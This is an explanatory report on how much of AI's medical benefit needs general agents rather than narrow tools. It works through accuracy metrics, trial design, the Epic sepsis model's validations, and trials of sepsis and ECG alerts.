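# How much of AI's medical benefit requires general agents and how much narrow tools can deliver

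## What "narrow tool" and "general agent" mean, and how medical benefit is measured

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) tool does one job, such as scoring hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or marking suspicious spots on a mammogram. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Today that usually means a large language model (LLM), which has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do nearly all mental work on its own, at or above human level.

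People who favor building general agents often cite curing disease as a reason. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre replies that biologists and doctors with powerful AI tools could get nearly all of the benefit without AGI. He admits that cures would arrive later and calls the delay "a real cost".

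AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, appears in both essays. Amodei calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain" and takes its success as a hint of what general systems will do. Aguirre also lists it as narrow, and adds that it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Because each side can claim AlphaFold's success, it does little to settle their disagreement. It is more useful to examine each medical use of AI separately, asking what it has done for patients and which features of the system produced the benefit.

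### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre splits AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's input or oversight. Generality is breadth of scope, including the ability to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. All three come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the others. An auction-bidding bot acts by itself, but it can only bid and is not especially intelligent. A small language model can discuss any topic, but not very well, and it takes no action. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else.

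AGI in the full sense combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, and Aguirre's "Tool AI" stays under human control by lacking at least one. Amodei's "powerful AI" also combines all three, since it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and can work on a task independently for days or weeks. The split is useful to people building AGI as well as to its opponents. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, also treats performance, generality and autonomy as separate attributes.

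An agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions itself. It can be narrow or general, depending on how many different goals it can pursue. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, gives Tesla's Autopilot as its example of agentic AI. Autopilot steers and brakes on its own, but it can only drive. A device that reads a diabetic's blood sugar and sets the insulin dose without human approval is also a narrow agent.

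A broad system can also lack independence. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenyan clinics in which a general-purpose language model assisted clinicians, who still treated the patients themselves. A general agent has both breadth and independence, and can act across many domains as a skilled person can.

The term "agentic AI" has no settled meaning in medicine. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) reserves it for networks of cooperating agents, and notes that other writers use it interchangeably with "AI agent". The paper also makes a distinction that matters for judging autonomy, between a human in the loop, who takes part in the decisions, and a human on the loop, who supervises.

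The three properties are distinct, but Aguirre grants that pushing one of them very hard usually raises the others. He adds that a highly capable general model is difficult to keep from becoming an agent, since programmers can wrap it in software that lets it act. He also grants that a narrow task may require broad knowledge. Driving safely, for example, requires a good deal of understanding of the world. Some medical tasks may be similar, so a narrow system may not be able to do them even though each is a single task.

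### Delivering known medicine and discovering new medicine

AI can improve health by helping clinicians deliver existing medicine or by helping scientists discover new medicine, and the two may require different kinds of AI. Amodei's argument is mainly about discovery. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, and says he does not mean a tool for analysing data. A sepsis alert, by contrast, is meant to get a known treatment to a patient sooner.

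Health care delivery has a lot of room to improve. *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare* (2020) reports that about 60% of care follows guidelines, about 30% is waste or of low value, and care harms at least 10% of patients. In 2005, Steven Woolf and Robert Johnson of Virginia Commonwealth University compared the benefits of better delivery with those of new drugs. Their "break-even point" is the improvement at which a new drug saves as many lives as full delivery of the old one would. According to VCU News, they found that statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and clot-busting drugs had not reached this point despite billions in investment. They estimated that for every heart-attack death prevented by Crestor, a newer statin, older statins and simple reminders, such as sticky notes on patients' charts, would have prevented seven. In its summary, the American Academy of Family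 Physicians noted that the US agency for improving care had about 1% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health.

In a hypothetical hospital, 40 of every 1,000 patients admitted develop sepsis. Without treatment, 16 of the 40 would die, and prompt antibiotics for all 40 would prevent 10 of those deaths. Staff treat only 24 of the 40 (60%) in time, so they prevent 6 deaths and 10 patients die. Treating the other 16 in time would save 4 more lives. To match that total, a new antibiotic that reached only the same 24 patients would have to prevent 10 deaths instead of 6, or two thirds more than the old one.

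The sum assumes that the 16 missed patients would gain as much from treatment as the 24. They may gain less, because the sickest patients gain most and may already be the most likely to get treatment. Even if every patient in the invented hospital got antibiotics in time, 6 would still die, and only a new treatment could save them. So a hospital alert's results neither support nor refute a forecast about discovering new treatments.

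### Accuracy, process and outcome

Suppose the hospital buys an alert that computes a risk score for each patient and flags those above a threshold. Of every 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis, and the alert flags 128 patients, including 32 of those 40. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 864 out of 960, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 32 out of 128, or 25%. Staff who learn that three in four alerts are false may stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

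Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where 10 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alert will flag 8 patients who have it and 99 who don't, so only 7.5% of its alarms will be correct.

If the hospital lowers the threshold until the alert catches 36 of the 40 patients with sepsis, the alert might also flag 288 patients without it, so that one alarm in nine is right. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the condition has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented hospital has 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 34,560 of them. Even with an AUC of 0.90, eight out of nine alarms can be false.

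Accuracy figures can also leave out patients for whom the software produced no result. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that looked for the eye disease glaucoma in two Australian general practices. Its AUC of 0.80 and sensitivity of 65% cover only the 277 of 414 participants who had images it could analyse.

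Accuracy is evidence that software sorts patients correctly in the setting where it was tested. A process measure records the care that patients received, such as a new diagnosis or the time to antibiotics. In one trial that Jain and colleagues review, AI reading of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of low ejection fraction, a weakly pumping heart, from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, an AI marker for dementia, used alone, did not increase diagnoses or diagnostic assessments.

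A patient outcome is a result that matters to the patient, such as death, illness or recovery. An accurate alert saves a life only if a nurse reads it, a doctor agrees with it, the patient gets antibiotics sooner, and the earlier treatment makes a difference.

Most research has focused on measures other than patients' health. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 3 reported accuracy alone, 13 reported process measures, 4 recorded clinicians acting on the AI's advice, and none measured patients' health, though one had enrolled 30,405 people. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found favourable results in 70 of 86 trials, but the main endpoint in 46 of the 86 was diagnostic yield or performance.

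The label "clinical outcome" can hide whether an AI improved patients' health. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) found positive results in 40 of 54 trials, but it counts both diagnostic accuracy and mortality as "clinical" outcomes. It even describes Han's review as one in which most trials improved clinical outcomes. Jain and colleagues, who kept the categories apart, found two primary care trials that measured outcomes important to patients. Neither showed a benefit from the AI, and in one, a measure of physical function favoured usual care.

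The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, but Angus and colleagues point out that clearance does not necessarily require evidence that patients do better.

### The size of an effect and its cause

If 8 of the 40 patients with sepsis die with the alert switched on, instead of 10, the risk of death falls from 25% to 20%. The absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is 5 divided by 25, or 20%. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, or 20, meaning that one life is saved for every 20 patients with sepsis. Across all 1,000 admissions, the relative reduction is still 20%, but the absolute reduction falls to 0.2 percentage points and the number needed to treat rises to 500. Staff will have answered 64 alarms for each life saved. Many trials report an odds ratio instead. Here the odds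 of dying fall from 10:30 to 8:32, a ratio of 0.75, which makes the benefit look slightly larger than the risk ratio of 0.80 does.

Two fewer deaths among 40 patients could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had compared 40 patients with the alert and 40 without, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from 23 percentage points fewer deaths to 13 points more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 25% to 20%, a trial needs about 1,100 patients with sepsis in each group, and therefore about 55,000 admissions. The median trial in Han's review had 359 patients. A trial that small may miss a modest benefit and find no significant difference. Accuracy is much easier to measure than survival, which largely explains the choice of endpoints.

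The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare the year before the alert with the year after, but other things change too, including staff, the flu season and who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 10 of 40 patients with sepsis died in the year before the alert. If the alert saves nobody but leads doctors to diagnose 10 more patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway, 10 of 50 die the next year, and mortality falls from 25% to 20%. Jain and colleagues judged a before-and-after study of urinary tract infections, in which treatment success rose from 75% to 80%, to be at serious risk of bias for similar reasons, even though it had a comparison group.

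A randomized trial assigns patients to the tool or to usual care by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the tool. This is difficult with an alert, because doctors may apply what they learned from it to patients in the usual-care group. A cluster-randomized trial therefore assigns whole wards or clinicians. The Kenyan trial randomized 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. Because patients in the same cluster resemble one another, this design needs more patients for the same precision, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 50 sepsis patients to a ward and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the trial that needed 55,000 admissions needs nearly 110,000.

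In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool, and groups of wards switch it on one after another in random order until all of them have it. Researchers can compare wards with and without the tool in the same month, so a flu season that affects all the wards does not distort the comparison. The method depends more on statistical modelling of time trends than a plain cluster trial does.

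### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to a sepsis alert and to an AI scientist. Did patients do better, and does the study's design allow the improvement to be attributed to the AI? Which of autonomy, generality and intelligence did the system have? If it fell short, would more generality or autonomy have fixed the problem?

If the invented alert saves nobody, the answer to the last question depends on why. If nurses ignore it because three alarms in four are false, a more accurate score would help, and a narrow tool can provide one. If the false alarms come from patients whose notes already explain their fever, the system needs to read the notes, which requires something closer to a language model. If the alert is right but the prescription then waits an hour for a signature, autonomy would save the hour, but it would mean letting software prescribe. If the ward has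 too few nurses to give the drug, none of the three properties makes much difference.

Trials seldom answer this question directly. Han and colleagues sort their 86 trials by whether the AI was compared with clinicians, routine care or clinicians working unassisted. In the 54 trials collected by Ceccarelli and colleagues, the control groups got nothing, standard care or a service delivered by people. Neither set of comparisons includes a general system tested against a narrow one. There is also more evidence on narrow tools, because researchers must specify what a trial is testing, and Angus and colleagues observe that this is hard when a tool can help with many tasks. Evidence for general systems is therefore thin partly because they are difficult to test.

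## The Epic sepsis alert and why it failed

Epic Systems, an American company, sells hospitals software for electronic patient records. In 2018 it added a sepsis alert to this software, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the alert perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

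Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta and colleagues put US adult hospitalizations for sepsis at 1.7 million a year and cite studies in which mortality rose by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment. If the delay itself causes the rise, an alert that got every patient treated three hours sooner would cut a 25% risk of death to about 22%, saving about 3 lives per 100 patients with sepsis.

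Early sepsis is hard to recognize because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, then at the University of Michigan, explains that doctors often can't be certain of sepsis until afterwards.

### How the model turns a record into an alarm

Epic's first model is a penalized logistic regression, a simple and well-understood statistical formula. It takes items from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medications, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the products to get a total, z. In the standard form of the method, z becomes a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Epic chose the weights to fit past patients, using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organizations. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit the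 quirks of one sample.

The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. When a patient's score reaches the hospital's threshold, a warning appears. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

The model is about as narrow as medical AI gets. It has one task and almost no autonomy, since it can only warn. Its designers chose in advance which parts of the patient's record it uses.

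### The Michigan validation

In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published the first large independent test. They retrospectively compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis and that the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

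| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 hospitalizations it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

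Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, so most did not need the alert. That leaves 183 patients whom the alert might have helped, or 7% of everyone with sepsis. The alert flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, about 38 for each of those patients. If a nurse or doctor spent 15 minutes on each flagged hospitalization, it would take nine and a half hours of staff time to find one patient whose treatment was late.

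Epic disputed the study in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. Attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one and get fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model, used live, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

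As Epic says, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but the threshold Michigan used, 6, was within Epic's own range. At that threshold the alert already missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. A different threshold would not have improved the AUC either. The company and its critics agree on the 183 patients, but disagree about whether 38 evaluations for each one is reasonable.

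### Alarms that came after the doctors had acted

A later Michigan study suggests why Epic's figures looked so much better than Singh's. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the late scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
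|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff first ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most to a patient, because an alarm is useful only if nobody has yet thought of sepsis. In that row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which shows whether tissues are short of oxygen) before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's score fell furthest when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already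 suspected sepsis.

Another reason for the drop is that the record holds little information early in a stay, and a simple formula cannot extract much from it, whatever its inputs. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found similar results in Houston. Their paper, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 encounters from 2023, when the alert was live. The alert appeared in 7,183 encounters, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those. The reported sensitivity was 14.7%, but that calculation leaves out 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert but not within that window. Across all 5,433 sepsis cases, the sensitivity was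 10%. Over the whole hospital stay, the alert appeared for 41.5% of patients with sepsis, but in half of those cases it came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The design of the pop-up may have contributed, since it appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, only three of which concern the sepsis model. The pooled AUC of those three is 0.65, below Epic's range. The review counts 922,754 patients, but that overstates the evidence because two of the three studies cover overlapping years at the same Michigan hospital. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

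### The revised model

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models. Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a research definition called Sepsis-3, which requires that staff order cultures and antibiotics and that the patient's organ function worsen by a set amount. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients.

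The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it and put it to use. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version, running unseen on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

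Dutta and colleagues also found weaknesses when they tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 but fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, about one alarm in nine was correct.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining at three other hospitals in the Boston area. The usual method judges the model by each patient's highest score, taken from the hours just before sepsis for patients who get it and from the whole, usually short, stay for everyone else. By this method, the AUC was 0.86. Checking the scores hour by hour, for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts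 for every true one. Staff receive alerts one at a time and don't know which patients will develop sepsis, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

### What happened to patients

None of these accuracy studies measured whether patients lived longer. The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 patients to either standard care or standard care plus a sepsis flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the alert as Epic's. The trial ran in 2019, so it used the first version, which performed badly at Michigan.

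Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group. They were also alive and out of hospital for 24.1 of the next 28 days, against 22.5. Both differences were statistically significant, and the alert group did not receive more antibiotics or fluids overall. If an hour's delay raises mortality by only 4%, a gain of 42 minutes seems too small to explain 1.6 extra days. The pharmacist's attention may have helped in other ways, or chance may have enlarged the difference. The trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist, and it took place in one department over five months.

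Another result is far larger and much less believable. A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's score. Afterward, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a statistical model trained on the earlier patients. Long stays and antibiotic use were also less common than predicted.

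That is a fall of a third in deaths from all causes. Sepsis contributes to roughly one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so to account for that fall, the alert would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. The "after" period ran only from late August to late December 2024, which leaves out most of the winter, while the "before" period covered more than a year. The study also covers about 195 encounters a day before the switch and 111 a day after it, so the two groups of patients may differ for reasons unrelated to the alert. The alert may have helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

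Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with Epic's model. The MetroHealth trial remains the strongest evidence of benefit, and its distinctive feature was a pharmacist who received the message and could act on it.

### Whether a more general or autonomous system would have avoided the failure

Epic labeled the training data for its first model by whether hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing practice varies between hospitals and departments, and, as Singh told Malcom, clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained on such data predicts whom doctors will diagnose and when. Switching to the Sepsis-3 definition kept the tool narrow and probably accounts for part of the improvement. But the labels still depend on clinicians, because a patient counts as free of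 sepsis if nobody ordered cultures and antibiotics. Experts also disagree about who has sepsis. Under three official definitions, the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham contained 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases.

A language model could help here by reading the notes. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* describes one at UC San Diego Health that does the 63-step chart review behind a national measure of sepsis care. It can scan hundreds of charts within seconds, while human reviewers take months to review a few cases. Breadth is useful for this work, but autonomy is not needed, since people can check the labels before training a model on them.

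The first model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Developers of a narrow model can leave such inputs out. The problem could get worse with a model that reads everything, because a doctor's note that mentions possible sepsis is an even stronger clue than an order for a blood culture.

Autonomy is a more plausible source of improvement, since an agent could order a test it needs. The alert's second version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and the Michigan validation excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. Software that ordered a blood count on arrival for patients who looked unwell would narrow that gap, but so would a standing instruction for the triage nurse to order one.

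With the second version of the model, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Wong and colleagues found that the model did worse at specialist referral centres, where patients are more complicated and more of them develop sepsis well after admission. A narrow tool can be retrained on local data to address this, but Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, which a small hospital might take years to collect. A general-purpose model that worked reasonably well without local data would be valuable there, but none of these validations tested one, and the hospital would still have to choose its own threshold.

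False alarms still outnumber true ones with the second version because sepsis is uncommon. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60%, meaning that 60% of alerts are correct, might reasonably balance useful warnings against alert fatigue. In the four-system study, 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis. At that rate, an alert that catches 60% of cases needs a specificity of about 98.6% to reach that predictive value. The best of the four systems had a specificity of 96%.

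Hospitals often respond to alert fatigue by muting repeat alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, correct alert in a patient who develops sepsis. False alarms can also lead to needless antibiotics and draw staff away from patients whom the alert missed.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports on COMPOSER, a sepsis alert in another hospital system, after its developers added a language model to read the notes in uncertain cases. This reduced the burden somewhat, as the share of alerts that clinicians dismissed as "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed. It is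 still the most direct evidence here that breadth helps, although the language model did only one narrow job inside a narrow tool.

Giving the software authority to treat would have made the first model's errors more dangerous. If it had started antibiotics at every alert in the Michigan study, it would have treated 6,128 hospitalized patients who did not have sepsis to reach 183 sepsis patients whose treatment was late. An agent that investigated each alert before passing it on might do better. It could read the chart, ask a nurse to repeat a measurement and drop the alerts that had another explanation. That would take broad medical knowledge and good judgement, and its errors would be harder to see because nobody would hear about the alerts it wrongly dropped.

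Epic released the model three years before it was independently validated at Michigan in 2021. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" behind such products, while Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency". More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in 2025, four years after the Michigan results. The second version was also widely used before its first large multicentre validation, which appeared in February 2026. It was already running in 731 hospitals by August 2025.

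A more capable system would not have changed this, and a general one would have been harder to test. Regulators can require evidence before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins in May 2026, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026). Hospitals can also test these models themselves. Patel and colleagues advise them to run any such model silently first, with its scores hidden from everyone on the wards. Mass General Brigham did this with Epic's second version for five and a half months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it.

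## Hospital alerts that were followed by fewer deaths

Researchers have tracked deaths in studies of several other narrow hospital alerts, including some randomized trials with tens of thousands of patients. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Epic's model, although two of the best-known results come from non-randomized studies.

### TREWS: prompt answers against slow ones

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of it in 2022. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality was 18.7% lower among flagged sepsis patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation took longer.

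A slow response to an alert may mean that the ward was short of staff, and patients on such a ward may do worse with or without an alert. Suppose 200 flagged patients have sepsis and the alert helps none of them. Half arrive on quiet shifts, and 15% of them die. The other half arrive on busy shifts, and 20% of them die. Staff respond promptly to 80 of the 100 alerts on quiet shifts and 20 of the 100 on busy shifts. Among the 100 patients whose alerts got a prompt response, 16 die (12 + 4), and among the other 100, 19 die (3 + 16). Deaths are about 16% lower in the prompt group only because more of its patients arrived on quiet shifts.

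Adams told Freethink that the team tried to control for as many such factors as possible, and the researchers call the result an association. Adjustment works for factors that hospitals record, such as age and laboratory results, but records seldom show how busy a nurse was. Bias can also make prompt responses to alerts look less useful than they are, if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

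Even with adjustment, the study also can't show how many patients would die without TREWS, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to install it. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study estimates only the benefit of responding quickly.

### COMPOSER: before against after

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), uses a neural network to predict whether sepsis will begin within four hours. To reduce false alarms, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data look too unlike its training data (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

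*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied patients with sepsis in two emergency departments, 5,065 from the 705 days before a sepsis alert went live and 1,152 from the 145 days after. After the alert went live, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model of the earlier trend predicted. The paper reports this as a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, and an estimated 22 lives saved.

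The death rate before the alert was 10.3%, however, so more than half of the 1.9 points depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The prediction may be right, since it accounted for the season and how ill the patients were, but the study had no comparison hospital without the alert during the same months.

The departments also saw more sepsis patients after the alert, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2 before it, while sepsis deaths stayed at about three every four days. The alert may have led staff to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, suggest this as one reason before-and-after studies report large falls in mortality after modest improvements in care. At UCSD, though, organ-function scores and lactate levels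 were the same in both periods, and the extra cases may reflect a busy winter.

The improvement in care looks too small to explain the improvement in survival. The full set of recommended tests and treatments reached 53.4% of patients on time, against a predicted 48.4%. If those 5 extra patients in every 100 had an average risk of death and the treatment saved all who would have died, that would prevent about 0.6 deaths per 100 patients, not 1.9. The alert may have helped in ways this measure misses, such as getting antibiotics sooner to patients who would have received all their care on time anyway. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves people with little access to care.

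Before-and-after designs are common in this field. A rapid review by AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, found 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts with no separate comparison group, and only eight other primary studies that qualified for full review.

### Three large randomized trials

Three large trials randomized wards or patients. The last column of the table gives the risk of death with the alert relative to the risk without it, so 0.85 means a 15% lower risk. For the electrocardiogram alert and CONCERN, the figure is a hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time.

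| Alert | Patients or stays | Died, with alert | Died, without | Relative effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, sepsis, Saudi Arabia | 60,055 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Electrocardiogram, Taiwan | 15,965 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| CONCERN, any deterioration, US | 60,893 | 0.55% | 0.95% | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in 45 wards across five hospitals. The trial randomly assigned when staff on each ward would start seeing a sepsis alert, with five wards switching at a time. Until then, the alert ran silently. Raw death rates were almost equal with and without the visible alert, and the 15% reduction in deaths appeared only after adjustment.

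The adjustment makes sense because patients with the alert in a stepped-wedge trial come mostly from the later months. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of the alert group and 5.2% of the control group. Suppose the death rate without an alert is 3% in the first half of a trial and 4% in the second half, and that the alert cuts it by 15%. If three quarters of the control patients arrive in the first half and three quarters of the alert patients in the second, 3.25% of the control patients and 3.19% of the alert patients die, a raw reduction of only about 2%.

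The result depends on how well the statistical model tracked mortality through a pandemic. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, rates SCREEN's internal validity as moderate, partly for this reason. It also lists possible harms. Even after adjustment, more patients in the alert group had emergency resuscitation calls (1.0% against 0.6%), started dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%) or were infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics (0.6% against 0.5%). If the adjustment failed to capture how ill the later patients were, these harms may not be real and the benefit may be larger than reported. But the alert may have caused some of the harms by prompting more fluids and antibiotics.

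The Taiwanese trial, reported by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, was unusual in making death its main endpoint. The cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI in *When medical AI is lifesaving* and found none that did. The trial used a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of dying by analyzing an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each patient was randomly allocated to the alert or to usual care, and 39 doctors treated both groups. If a patient in the alert group had a high risk score, the doctor received a warning that ended, according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions."

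One fewer patient died for about every 140 randomized, though the confidence interval almost reaches 1. The reduction came mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, where the hazard ratio was 0.69. Doctors received warnings only for those patients, which fits the idea that the warnings caused the reduction. Among them, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. If about a tenth of the patients were high-risk, that is roughly 19 cardiac deaths against 2, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

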